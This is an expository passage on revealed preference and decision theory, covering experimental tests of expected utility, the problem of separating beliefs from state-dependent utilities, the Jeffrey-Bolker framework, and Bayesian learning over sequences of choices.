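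The Wald-Pearce lemma also explains this when applied to plans. Suppose the agent will roll a die and face the first menu if it rolls a one and the second otherwise. It plans to take C from the first and (0, 0.1) from the second. On average over the die, this plan yields about 0.33 in state 1 and 0.42 in state 2. Planning to take (0, 3) from the first menu and (1, 0) from the second would yield about 0.83 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. The original plan is therefore strictly dominated, although neither of its choices is strictly dominated within its own menu. For any finite collection of choices, a single belief rationalizes all of them unless some way of drawing the menu at random makes the agent's plan strictly dominated.

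In *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, Border (1992) proved a related result for choice functions, which specify what the agent takes from every menu. A choice function either fits expected utility or is dominated ex ante for some prior. The die in the example above serves as the prior. Zambrano describes Border's condition as stochastic dominance, which compares acts by their chances of reaching each level of outcome. That condition uses only the order of the outcomes, so it is harder to violate than one based on known utilities.

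Epstein (1999), in *Are Probabilities Used in Markets?*, gave another test that works without known utilities. He identified a pattern of asset purchases that no investor could show if its preferences depended on probabilities. Suppose asset 1 pays $1 in state 1, asset 2 pays $1 in state 2, and an investor has $10 to spend. When asset 1 costs 20 cents and asset 2 costs 10 cents, the investor buys 40 units of asset 1 and 20 of asset 2. If it thought state 2 at least as likely as state 1, it could have swapped the quantities, faced prospects at least as good, and had $2 left to buy more. So it must think state 1 is likelier. If the prices are then reversed and the investor buys 20 units of asset 1 and 40 of asset 2, the same argument shows that it thinks state 2 is likelier.

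No single belief fits both purchases. This requires only that the investor prefers more money to less, so it holds for every fixed utility function that increases with money.

### The Ellsberg pattern

Epstein offered this as a market version of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a version of Ellsberg's experiment with two bags of 20 chips each. Bag A holds 10 orange chips and 10 green ones. Bag B holds only orange and green chips, but the subjects don't know how many of each. A bet on a color pays a prize if a chip of that color comes out of the bag.

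Ellsberg argued that many people would rather bet on bag A, whose contents are known, whichever color wins. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a bet on bag A is worth 0.5 for either color. If *q* is the agent's probability of drawing orange from bag B, a bet on that bag is worth *q* for orange and 1 − *q* for green. Preferring bag A both times requires *q* < 0.5 and 1 − *q* < 0.5, which can't both hold because the probabilities of orange and green must add up to 1. Choosing other utilities for winning and losing doesn't help, because there are only two outcomes and winning is the better one.

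An agent with *q* = 0.5 is indifferent between the bags and so can choose bag A every time. The experimenters added a small bonus to rule out this explanation. Each subject first picked a color and then chose between the bags three times, once with a bonus for bag A, once with equal prizes and once with a bonus for bag B. In the laboratory the prize was $10 and the bonus was 50 cents. If utility is linear in money, someone who still chooses bag A when bag B pays $10.50 must think the chance of drawing their color from bag B is at most 10/21, or about 48%. But then the other color has a chance of at least 52%, so they should have picked that color and bet on bag B.

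About 44% of the students chose bag A all three times. So did 26% of the subjects in an online panel, who played for $100 with a $5 bonus. If people in either group accepted what the experimenters told them about bag A, no belief about bag B makes this behavior optimal.

The cautious agent in Chen and Luo's example, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a range of beliefs, would behave this way. It has no single belief, though, so its behavior is outside the reachable set.

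### Experiments with portfolios

The main experiment by Echenique and colleagues looked more like investing. Subjects divided 100 tokens between two accounts, each of which paid out only if a certain event occurred. The two accounts converted tokens into money at different rates, and these rates changed from question to question. Each subject answered 20 questions without being told how likely the events were.

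There were three underlying states. In one version, they were the possible colors of a chip from a bag of blue, yellow and red chips in unknown proportions. In the other, they were a large rise, a small change or a large fall in a simulated stock price. Half of the questions set the first state against the other two, and half set the first two against the third. A subject therefore needed beliefs that were consistent across both kinds of question. In the laboratory, 127 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, did both versions. In the panel, 764 American adults did the stock version, and the analysis covers the 501 who used a desktop or laptop computer.

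Fixing the utility function would greatly restrict a subject's answers in this setting. Suppose a subject's utility is the logarithm of the money received. The best choice is then to put 100*p* tokens in the first account, where *p* is the probability of its event, whatever the exchange rates are. The subject would therefore use only two splits across all 20 questions, each repeated ten times, with at least as many tokens on the first two states together as on the first state alone.

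The tests that Echenique and colleagues ran were much more lenient. They let each subject have any utility function for money that was increasing and concave, meaning that the subject preferred more money and was not fond of risk. They also allowed any belief that gave every state a positive probability. The utility function and the belief had to stay the same for all 20 questions. The shares of subjects who passed were:

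| | students, stock price | students, chips | panel, stock price |
|---|---|---|---|
| some consistent ranking of portfolios | 58% | 67% | 44% |
| not excluded by Epstein's condition | 48% | 62% | 40% |
| expected utility with one belief | 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| lowest expected utility over a range of beliefs | 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The first row uses "utility" in the broad sense common in economics. A subject passes if some function assigns a number to each whole portfolio so that the subject always picks the affordable portfolio with the highest number. The function need not involve probabilities. The second row also requires subjects to put at least as many tokens on an event as on any event contained in it when the exchange rates are the same.

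Two of the 127 subjects passed the expected utility test with the chips, and none passed it with the stock price. In the panel, nine of 501 passed. The test let the observer choose the utility function, so even fewer might pass if a particular concave one were fixed in advance. For almost all of these subjects, the 20 choices taken together lie outside the reachable set of every concave utility function. The test doesn't show this for utility functions that favor risk. Other economists have a method that doesn't assume risk aversion, but Echenique and colleagues note that it is hard to compute in this case.

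The test is also strict because it requires exact maximization in 20 questions, with a slider that moves in hundredths of a token. A subject who has a single belief can fail by setting the slider slightly off. Most subjects did respond to prices in the right direction. In the stock version, 92% of the students tended to buy less of an asset when it was relatively more expensive.

To find out whether small mistakes could explain the failures, the researchers calculated how much they would have to distort relative prices from one question to another before the choices fit expected utility. According to their earlier work, distorting the prices is equivalent to letting the beliefs vary. For the median student, the largest change needed was a factor of about 2.3 with the stock price and 2 with the chips. The odds that such a student assigned to the events would therefore have had to roughly double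 between some questions, though nothing about the chips or the stock had changed, and that is a large change to attribute to mistakes in moving a slider.

Allowing subjects a range of beliefs accounted for only one of the failures in the whole experiment. This is evidence against the explanation that people don't form a probability when nobody gives them one. Echenique and colleagues also cite their earlier analysis of three online surveys in which participants knew the probabilities. Of more than 3,000 people, five made choices that fit expected utility. Uncertainty about the odds can't account for the other participants' choices, and attributing different beliefs to them would not be a natural way to explain those choices.

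## Where value ends and belief begins: state-dependent utility

Without the convention that each outcome has the same utility in every state, many different beliefs can fit the same ranking of acts.

The best-known example comes from letters between Savage and the mathematician Robert Aumann, which the economist Jacques Drèze helped to make public in 1987. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops it in detail. Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

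Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a 60% chance of surviving. His utility is proportional to the money he wins, but each dollar would be worth only half as much to him without her. A ticket that pays $10 if she survives is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to him. A ticket that pays $30 if she dies is worth 0.4 × ½ × 30, which is also 6. A decision theorist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Mr. Smith either way will infer from this tie that he gives her a 75% chance. Every other choice he makes between such bets will also fit 75%.

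### Only the product of probability and utility shows

Mr. Smith has a state-dependent utility, which values the same outcome differently in different states. The decision theorist goes wrong because a probability and a utility affect the ranking of acts only through their product. For any belief *q* that gives every state a positive probability,

$$p(s)\,u(x)=q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)\right]$$

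The right-hand side is also a probability multiplied by a utility, but the utility in the brackets now varies with the state. Summing each side over all the states gives every act the same expected utility under either description, so both descriptions rank the acts the same way.

The state value *V*ₛ(*x*) is the probability of state *s* multiplied by the utility of *x* in that state. It measures how much getting *x* in state *s* adds to the value of an act. Mr. Smith's state values are 0.6*x* if his wife survives and 0.2*x* if she dies. His bets fit probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with utilities of *x* and *x*/2, but they also fit probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 with a utility of 0.8*x* in both states.

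This means we can give all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms the same prior, as Baccelli points out. Suppose one walker puts rain at 30% and another puts it at 60%, and both have utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for the three umbrella outcomes. The first leaves the umbrella at home and the second carries it. We could say instead that both put rain at 50%, but that the first walker's utilities are 0.6 times as large when it rains and 1.4 times as large when it doesn't, while the second's are 1.2 times as large when it rains and 0.8 times as large when it doesn't. Every act keeps its expected utility, so both walkers behave as before, but they now differ in their utilities instead of their beliefs.

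Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On this view, which the draft applies to state-dependent utility among other theories, the two descriptions here are more than two ways of writing down the same facts. For example, a 60% chance and a 75% chance could lead Mrs. Smith to different decisions about the operation.

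### A belief that changes with the currency

Drèze raised the problem in 1961, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Edi Karni later returned to it. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane stated it particularly clearly, using two currencies. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out a version in which the states are exchange rates.

Suppose a euro will buy one dollar in state 1 and two dollars in state 2, and the agent can exchange its money once it learns the rate. The agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $2 in state 1 and one that pays $2 in state 2, and the same holds for any other dollar amount. An observer who treats a dollar as worth the same in both states concludes that the agent gives each state a probability of 1/2.

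Another observer measures payoffs in euros. A ticket for €2 in state 1 is as good as a ticket for $2 in state 1, and so is a ticket for €1 in state 2. The agent is therefore indifferent between €2 in state 1 and €1 in state 2. If a euro is worth the same in both states and utility is proportional to money, then 2*q*₁ = *q*₂, so state 1 has probability 1/3 and state 2 has probability 2/3.

Both observers can apply Savage's theorem to the same choices, and each finds exactly one belief. The two beliefs differ because the dollar and the euro can't both keep the same utility from one state to the other. The gap can be as wide as one likes. If a euro bought nine dollars in state 2, the observer who counts in euros would give state 1 a probability of 1/10, even though the agent's choices between dollar tickets hadn't changed.

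If everything the agent wants to buy has a fixed dollar price, the dollar is the better measure of value, and the probability of 1/2 is presumably the right one. But the observer can't learn this from the agent's choices between tickets. So even if the agent's utility is fixed and equal to the amount of money it gets, the observer can't determine its belief without also knowing which currency to count that money in.

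### What beliefs can do when utility varies with the state

Now fix a utility function *u*(*s*, *x*), which may value the same outcome differently in different states, and let only the belief vary. Suppose the agent ranks every possible act, at least two states affect its ranking, and utility changes smoothly with the outcome, as it does with sums of money. If the agent ranks acts by adding up state values *V*ₛ(*x*), some belief produces that ranking from *u* exactly when, in every state,

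$$V_s(x)=k_s\,u(s,x)+c_s\qquad\text{with } k_s\ge 0$$

and *k*ₛ is positive in at least one state.

This is enough, as adding up an act's state values shows. The constants *c*ₛ contribute the same total to every act, so we can drop them without changing the ranking. Dividing the multipliers *k*ₛ by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the act's value becomes its expected utility under those probabilities.

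Conversely, suppose a belief *q* produces the ranking from *u*. Then the products *q*(*s*)*u*(*s*, *x*) are also state values for the ranking. Under the conditions above, two sets of state values can represent the same ranking only if multiplying all the values in one set by the same positive number and adding a constant for each state gives the other set. Each *V*ₛ must therefore be a non-negative multiple of *u*(*s*, ·) plus a constant.

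The Mr. Smith who gets half as much out of a dollar if his wife dies passes this test even if the observer assumes that his utility is *x* in both states. The multipliers are 0.6 and 0.2, which become probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to sum to 1. His actual utility differs from the assumed one only by a constant factor in one state, so a change in belief can account for the difference.

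Baccelli gives an extreme case in which a foreign visitor needs to predict an election and consults a local expert. The expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no prize would be worth having afterwards. Every prize therefore has the same value to the expert if that candidate wins, so the multiplier for that state is zero. The visitor would conclude from the expert's bets that the candidate has no chance.

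Mr. Smith could also react in a way that produces a ranking no belief can account for. In the case Baccelli calls the cautious husband, he gives his wife an even chance of surviving. His utility is *x* if she survives, but he would become more careful with money if she died, and his utility would then be √*x*. A ticket paying $4 if she dies is therefore worth as much to him as one paying $2 if she survives. If his utility were *x* in both states, he would have to put the probability of her death at 1/3. A ticket paying $100 if she dies is also worth as much to him as one paying $10 if she survives, which would put the probability at 1/11. No single belief fits both equivalences, because √*x* isn't a multiple of *x* plus a constant.

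His bets don't even put events in a consistent order of likelihood. Suppose he gives a probability of 10% to some event that can happen only if the operation succeeds. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on this event than on his wife's death, because the tickets are worth 10 and 5 to him. If the prize is $9, the tickets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he would rather bet on her death. This violates Savage's axiom P4. Bruno de Finetti's earlier method of inferring beliefs from bets worked only for people who are neutral about risk. Savage's method allows any attitude to risk, as long as it is the same in every state.

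Baccelli also considers a husband who would become an ascetic if his wife died and would then want as little money as possible. He gives her death a probability of 1/3, and his utility from *x* dollars is *x* if she lives and −*x* if she dies. He would rather hold a ticket that can never pay than one that pays $1 if she dies. To get his ranking from a utility of *x* in both states, the observer would need to give her death a probability of −1 and her survival a probability of 2.

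If the observer knows these state-dependent utilities and holds them fixed, the difficulty goes away. For the cautious husband, getting $100 if his wife dies has the same utility, 10, as getting $10 if she survives. His indifference between the two tickets therefore shows that he gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, and all his other choices are consistent with that probability.

### Hidden beliefs and visible desires

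Baccelli points out an asymmetry in these cases. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks the outcomes there, how it compares the gaps between them, or how averse it is to risk. Most decision theorists want to know only these things about an agent's utilities. On that view, choices among acts essentially identify the agent's desires but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified.

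Savage's approach was meant to measure both values and beliefs, and it is usually known as a way to measure beliefs. But an observer who has watched Mr. Smith place every possible bet knows a good deal about his attitude to money in each state and almost nothing about how likely he thinks his wife is to survive.

Baccelli adds that choices don't even show which states the agent considers possible. A state with zero probability has no effect on a ranking, and neither does a state in which the agent doesn't care what it gets. If utilities can vary with the state, a state that affects the agent's choices must have some positive probability, and a state that doesn't affect them can have any probability below 1. In states that have no effect, choices reveal the agent's desires no better than its beliefs. Baccelli also shows that the asymmetry disappears if both probabilities and utilities may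 vary with the act.

An observer who holds utility fixed still needs to know how much one state matters compared with another. It isn't enough to know that Mr. Smith prefers more money to less and is risk-neutral in both states. His bets can't test any belief unless the fixed utility function includes these comparisons across states.

### When options are propositions

Under Savage's axioms, an agent's attitude to risk shows in its choices, whatever it believes. This isn't true in the theory that Richard Jeffrey proposed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. There, the options are propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and the agent assigns each one a probability and a utility.

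*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) uses the example of a swim to show how utility depends on belief. If swimming with cramp has a utility of −20, swimming without it has a utility of 10, and the chance of cramp is 10%, the swim has a utility of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The utility of swimming with cramp is itself a probability-weighted average of the utilities of drowning and not drowning. In Bolker's version of the theory, one can keep dividing propositions this way forever without reaching an outcome whose utility is independent of the agent's beliefs.

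Jeffrey's agent, unlike Savage's, doesn't have to rank impossible acts, which Jeffrey considered an advantage. When the agent considers "*A* or *B*", *A* and *B* keep their relative probabilities. The agent therefore makes fewer comparisons, so more combinations of probabilities and utilities fit its ranking.

Let *P* and *V* be the agent's probabilities and utilities. Bolker proved that another pair represents the same ranking exactly when there are numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that

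$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\bigl(cV(A)+d\bigr),\qquad V'(A)=\frac{aV(A)+b}{cV(A)+d}$$

Three conditions apply. First, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, so that a higher *V* always means a higher *V*′. Second, *cV*(*A*) + *d* must be positive for every proposition the agent ranks, so that no probability is zero or negative. Third, *cV* + *d* must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that its probability stays 1.

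The transformation works because both *P*(*A*) and the product *P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) add up across mutually exclusive propositions. So does any linear combination of them, which means that *P*′ adds up as a probability must and *V*′ is still an average weighted by *P*′.

For a small case, take an agent that will receive $0, $1 or $3, thinks the three equally likely, and values money in proportion to the amount. With *a*, *c* and *d* all equal to 3/7 and *b* equal to 0, its utility for a sum *M* becomes *M*/(1 + *M*), and each probability grows in proportion to 1 + *M*:

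| proposition | *P* | *V* | *P*′ | *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1/3 | 3 | 4/7 | 0.75 |
| $1 or $3 | 2/3 | 2 | 6/7 | 0.67 |
| $0 or $3 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 5/7 | 0.60 |
| $1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/7 | 0.50 |
| $0 or $1 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 3/7 | 0.33 |
| $0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/7 | 0 |

The propositions are in the same order in both utility columns. Under *P* and *V*, the agent is neutral about risk and considers each sum equally likely, while under *P*′ and *V*′ it dislikes risk and is optimistic.

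Suppose now that the agent really does become averse to risk. It still thinks the three sums equally likely, but its utility for money changes from *M* to *M*/(1 + *M*). "$0 or $3" is then worth 0.375 and "$1" is worth 0.5, so the agent now prefers "$1" to "$0 or $3", reversing its earlier preference. An observer who insists that the agent's utility is still *M* can explain this by saying that the agent has become pessimistic, with probabilities of 4/7 for $0, 2/7 for $1 and 1/7 for $3. With those beliefs, "$0 or $3" is worth 0.6 and "$1" is worth 1. The rest of the new ranking also fits this explanation.

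In Savage's framework, the agent's choices would reveal the observer's mistake. The agent would now prefer a certain $1 both to $3 on heads and to $3 on tails, and the menu of A, B and C showed that no belief allows this with a utility of *M*. But in Jeffrey's framework one can't attach the prizes to the coin at will. The agent can rank the proposition "$3 and heads, or $0 and tails", but the probability of heads given that proposition depends on how likely $3 was compared with $0.

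Two observers can watch an agent's ranking change and disagree about whether its values stayed fixed. One uses the utility *M* both before and after the change and finds that only the agent's beliefs changed, while the other uses *M* before and *M*/(1 + *M*) after and finds that only its values changed. The rankings don't determine which observer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility makes the related point that Jeffrey's theory measures probability and utility together, and that the permitted changes of scale apply to the pair.

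Broome notes one exception. If the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, then *c* must be zero, because any other value would make *cV* + *d* negative for some proposition. The agent's ranking then fixes its probabilities completely, and its utilities are as definite as Savage's. But Broome finds it hard to say in ordinary terms what preferences an agent must have to meet this condition. Having utilities that are unlimited on only one side is not enough, and it need not mean that anything is extremely good or bad, since another choice of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* can bring the utilities within limits.

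### Rotating belief into value

Vladimir Nesov observed in 2009 that one can mix an agent's probabilities with its utilities without changing its preferences. Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, turns this into a picture, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow that goes *P* units to the right and *P* × *V* units up, where *P* is its probability and *V*, the slope of the arrow, is its utility. Placing the arrows of two mutually exclusive propositions end to end combines them. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle keeps their slopes in the same order, as long as no arrow ends up pointing left.

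In Demski's example, a traveler can go left or right, and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds they are in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to badlands, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a nice village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. Suppose the traveler also thinks that going left and going right are equally likely. Going left then has an expected value of 0.25, and going right −0.25.

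Demski turns the arrows by 30 degrees, but setting *a* = *d* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = −1/2 in the formula above shows the same effect with rounder numbers. The golden city's value becomes 2 and its probability falls from 1/4 to 1/8, while the badlands' value rises to −2/3 and their probability to 3/8. Going left is now worth 2/7 and going right −2/9, so left is still better. But the traveler's beliefs have become strange. The probability of being in Left World is only 2/7 if the traveler goes left, but 2/3 if the traveler goes right.

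A reader of the post objected that the path a person takes can't be correlated with a hidden fact in this way, and suggested requiring the world to be independent of the choice, which would rule out the transformed beliefs. Demski agreed that the correlation was peculiar but accepted it as a consequence of the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, and thought that Savage's axioms avoid it only by cheating. The objection seems right about the traveler. A person who has good reason to think the worlds equally likely on either path has a basis for that belief other than preferences. But requiring independence adds a restriction on which beliefs are admissible, and the traveler's ranking of propositions can't justify that restriction.

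Demski concludes that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation. Another reader preferred to derive the rules of probability from what makes beliefs coherent, before bringing in any preferences, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes. On that approach, the rotation concerns what one can infer from a ranking, and a person's degree of belief in rain can still be definite. A third reader compared the rotation with the risk-neutral probabilities that financial analysts use to price derivatives. Suppose a recession has a 20% chance and a dollar is worth twice as much to investors during one. Ignoring interest, they would pay about 33 cents for a claim to $1 in a recession. Analysts can price the claim by treating investors as risk-neutral and the chance of recession as 1/3, without believing that 1/3 is the real chance.

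Nesov also argued that one can't pick just any prior and then choose utilities to match a given ranking. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be equally likely, mutually exclusive outcomes, and suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. Then "*a* or *c*" is worth the average of *a* and *c*, which must be higher than the average of *b* and *c*, so no choice of utilities can make this agent prefer "*b* or *c*" to "*a* or *c*".

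Other probabilities easily produce the same preferences. Let *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities 10, 9 and 0 and probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Then "*a* or *c*" is worth 2, because *a* is unlikely compared with *c*, and "*b* or *c*" is worth 5. With these utilities fixed, beliefs can put the two combinations in either order, but they can't make the agent prefer *b* to *a*, or "*a* or *c*" to *a*.

Nesov took the example to show that choosing a prior is part of working out what an agent prefers, since some priors are wrong for a given set of preferences. The argument depends on the agent having preferences between combinations it may never have to choose between. Demski admits that requiring an agent to compare any two events "might be a little absurd", and would like a version that requires preferences only about things the agent can control.

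### Can choices alone separate the two?

Some followers of Frank Ramsey hope to start from an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. If the agent doesn't mind which side of the coin a prize depends on, whatever the prize, each side should have a probability of 1/2. Baccelli replies that the agent would be just as indifferent if one side had a probability of 1/3 and prizes mattered twice as much on that side. An observer who assumes that the event is neutral is therefore assuming what they were trying to find out.

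Drèze proposed looking at agents that can influence the events they bet on. Suppose an agent can make the probability of state 1 either 30% or 70% at no cost, and chooses whichever suits its bet. An observer who wants to redescribe its beliefs must multiply all its probabilities for state 1 by some number *t*₁ and those for state 2 by some *t*₂, and divide the utilities to match. Both pairs of probabilities must still add up to 1:

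$$0.3\,t_1+0.7\,t_2=1,\qquad 0.7\,t_1+0.3\,t_2=1$$

The only solution is *t*₁ = *t*₂ = 1, so no redescription is possible. If the agent's belief always stayed at 30%, only the first equation would apply, and *t*₁ = 5/3 and *t*₂ = 5/7 would change that belief to 50%.

Baccelli proves the general version, in which an agent with *n* states needs *n* linearly independent probability distributions, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. With three states, for instance, the distributions (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) are not enough, because the second is halfway between the other two.

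The proof assumes that exerting influence doesn't reduce the agent's utility, or reduces it by the same amount however the influence is used, and that the act doesn't alter how much each state matters. But effort usually does reduce utility, so a manager who works harder to make a good year more likely also loses something by doing so. In a later paper, Baccelli shows that this loss can exactly offset the better odds, so that the manager's choices again satisfy Savage's axioms and the observer faces the original problem again.

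Drèze and Aldo Rustichini held that choices can separate probabilities from utilities only if the agent can influence events. Baccelli disagrees, and the counterexample is the cautious agent that judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over a range of beliefs. If it puts the probability of state 1 between 30% and 70%, it uses 30% to evaluate bets that pay more in state 1 and 70% to evaluate bets that pay more in state 2. These are the same two distributions as before, so the same two equations apply, even though the agent can't influence events. Its choices can therefore reveal its range of beliefs, assuming that how much a state matters doesn't depend on the act.

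This doesn't help with an agent that maximizes expected utility under a single belief and can't influence events. Such an agent evaluates every act with the same distribution, which leaves only one equation. Baccelli concludes that its choices can't identify its belief. Even for the cautious agent, the range may reflect its dislike of uncertainty as well as what it thinks is likely.

Karni and David Schmeidler instead let the observer ask about hypothetical preferences. In the earlier example where a dollar is worth half as much to Mr. Smith if his wife dies, he is indifferent between a real bet that pays $10 if she survives and one that pays $30 if she dies. The decision theorist could also ask him to imagine an operation with a known 50% chance of success. He would then be indifferent between $10 if she survives and $20 if she dies, which shows that money matters half as much to him if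 she dies. The ratio of 3 in his real bets is therefore the product of a factor of 2 for how much money matters and a factor of 1.5 for his odds that she survives, so he believes she has a 60% chance of surviving.

Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way. The economist Robert Nau thinks that true probabilities make sense only as a starting point for the theory, known through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Relying on such reports is a problem for economists who want to infer everything from behavior, because Mr. Smith will never have to act on his answer about the imaginary operation. It is less clearly a problem for his wife, who could have asked him.

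## Sequences and frequencies of choice under learning

If an agent learns something between two choices, an observer cannot assume that the same belief explains both. Suppose the agent chooses C = (2, 2) over the bets (3, 0) and (0, 3), and then chooses (0, 0.1) over (1, 0). No single belief could explain both choices, but news that arrived between them could have lowered the agent's probability of state 1 from 40% to 5%, which would.

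An observer who doesn't know what the agent has heard can therefore rationalize more behavior. In some settings, the observer can rationalize almost any sequence of choices. In others, the observer can still rule out some sequences, and can rule out more after seeing how often each sequence occurs in a large population.

### A prior over whole histories

Zambrano's umbrella example illustrates a general theorem that any sequence of actions, paired with any sequence of weather, is optimal for some utility function and some prior. One can build the prior for a fixed utility function in the same way as for the walker.

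Suppose an agent chooses from A, B and C every day, with C worth 2, and each day has its own state. Over five days it picks A, C, B, B and A. The observer assumes that the agent gave state 1 a 90% chance before each choice of A, a 50% chance before C, and a 10% chance before each choice of B. To combine these forecasts into one prior, the observer treats the days as independent and multiplies their probabilities. The path of states 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 then has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 33%. A theorem by Andrei Kolmogorov guarantees that forecasts for infinitely many days also combine into a single distribution over paths.

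This agent obeys Bayes' rule. Each evening it learns the day's state and rules out every path that contradicts it. But the prior treats the days as independent, so the probabilities of tomorrow's states don't change. Suppose that on each of 100 days the prior probability is 90% for state 1 and 10% for state 2, and state 2 occurs every time. The prior probability of that sequence was 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but the agent still expects state 1 on day 101 with 90% probability.

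The agent's choices affect neither the states nor its later options, so it should maximize each day's expected utility separately, however much it discounts the future. By the Wald-Pearce lemma, a sequence is therefore reachable exactly when none of its actions is strictly dominated in that day's menu. If C is worth 2, every sequence of A, B and C is reachable. If C is worth 1, the reachable sequences are exactly those without C.

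*Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (Blume and Easley, 1993) proves a similar result for repeated games, in which the states are the other players' moves. The result covers any process in which players choose undominated actions independently in each round, possibly at random. For each round, some belief about the opponents makes the player's action best, and multiplying these beliefs across rounds gives a prior. Blume and Easley concluded that the hypothesis of Bayesian learning has little content in games unless one also restricts the players' priors.

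In one of their examples, a player correctly believes that its opponent is following a fixed list of moves. As the game goes on, the player becomes nearly certain of the true list, in the technical sense that its posterior converges to that list. But its prior gave move A the same probability *p* at every place on the list, independently, so it still predicts A with probability *p* in every round, having learned only the part of the list that the opponent has already played.

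Nyarko (1997), in *Convergence in economic models with Bayesian hierarchies of beliefs*, studied agents who have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Their actions converge to an equilibrium if the agents agree about which events are impossible and their best responses form a contraction, which roughly means that a change in what an agent expects of others changes its own best action by a smaller amount. Without a contraction, every random process of actions may be consistent with maximizing utility and updating by Bayes' rule.

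### Priors that evidence can move

The observer can rule out more sequences by admitting only priors under which the past is a guide to the future. For example, the observer can require the agent to treat the days as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a run of weather depends on how many rainy days it contains, not on their order.

Suppose the walker thinks that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, and initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. This prior is exchangeable. After *n* days, *r* of them rainy, her probability of rain is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it rained on 30 of the first 100 days, her probability is 31/102, or about 30%, and she leaves the umbrella at home. If the long-run share of rainy days is 30%, her forecasts converge to it. From some day on, she must always leave the umbrella at home, so she cannot carry it every other day forever.

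Exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee this. A walker who is certain that each day has an independent 50% chance of rain also treats the days as exchangeable. Her forecast never changes, and with the utilities in the umbrella table she is indifferent every morning, so any sequence of choices is rational for her. Zambrano likewise chooses a utility function that makes the agent indifferent at whatever fixed forecast it has. To exclude arbitrary sequences, the observer must also require the agent to be uncertain about the long-run share, as the walker with the even spread was.

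A prior can also respond to evidence because it gives some probability to the truth. Blume and Easley use a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, under which an agent's forecasts almost surely converge to the correct ones if her prior gives positive probability to every event that is possible under the true process. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% each day, independent of other days. The walker's prior gives 99% probability to the forecasts that the observer devised to fit her odd behavior, and 1% to the true process. Her forecasts will then almost surely approach 30%, and she will stop carrying the umbrella.

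Blume and Easley regard the condition as very strong because it covers events that depend on an entire infinite path. It also isn't necessary for forecasts to converge. The walker whose beliefs are spread evenly gives zero probability to a chance of exactly 30%, but her forecasts still converge.

Even an agent that learns the one number it was unsure of may not learn to forecast. In another of their examples, a point moves around the interval from 0 to 1. At each step, a point at *x* moves to 2*x* if *x* is at most 1/2 and to 2 − 2*x* otherwise. The agent doesn't know where the point started, but sees which half it is in after every step. It learns the starting position more and more precisely, but each step also doubles any remaining error, and the agent's probability that the point will next be in the lower half converges to 1/2. If rain fell whenever the point was in the upper half, a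 walker with the second set of umbrella utilities, whose threshold is 2/3, would eventually settle into leaving the umbrella behind every day, even though her forecasts had become no better than a coin toss.

### When an early choice depends on later news

In the results above, the payoff from each day's choice doesn't depend on the choices made on other days. De Oliveira and Lamba let the payoff depend on the entire sequence of actions. In their model, the observer knows the utility function but not the prior or the news, and the news doesn't depend on what the agent does.

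In their main example, a firm can invest in a project over two rounds, each costing 1. If the firm completes both rounds and conditions turn out to be good, the project returns 4. Otherwise it returns nothing.

| | don't invest | invest, then pull back | invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| conditions are good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| conditions are bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Investing and then pulling back loses 1 in both states, so a firm that had to commit to a plan at the start would never choose it. But suppose the firm can respond to news and initially thinks there is a 90% chance that conditions are good. Investing twice is then worth 1.6. After the first round, bad news lowers the chance to 10%. Continuing would be worth −1.6, so the firm does better to pull back and lose 1, which means that all three sequences can occur.

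A second example shows that some sequences remain unreachable. A firm can bet on technology X or Y now, or wait and bet later. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, but waiting multiplies the payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7, waiting and then betting correctly pays 3.5, which is more than the 3 from an immediate wrong bet. So neither immediate bet is sure to beat waiting.

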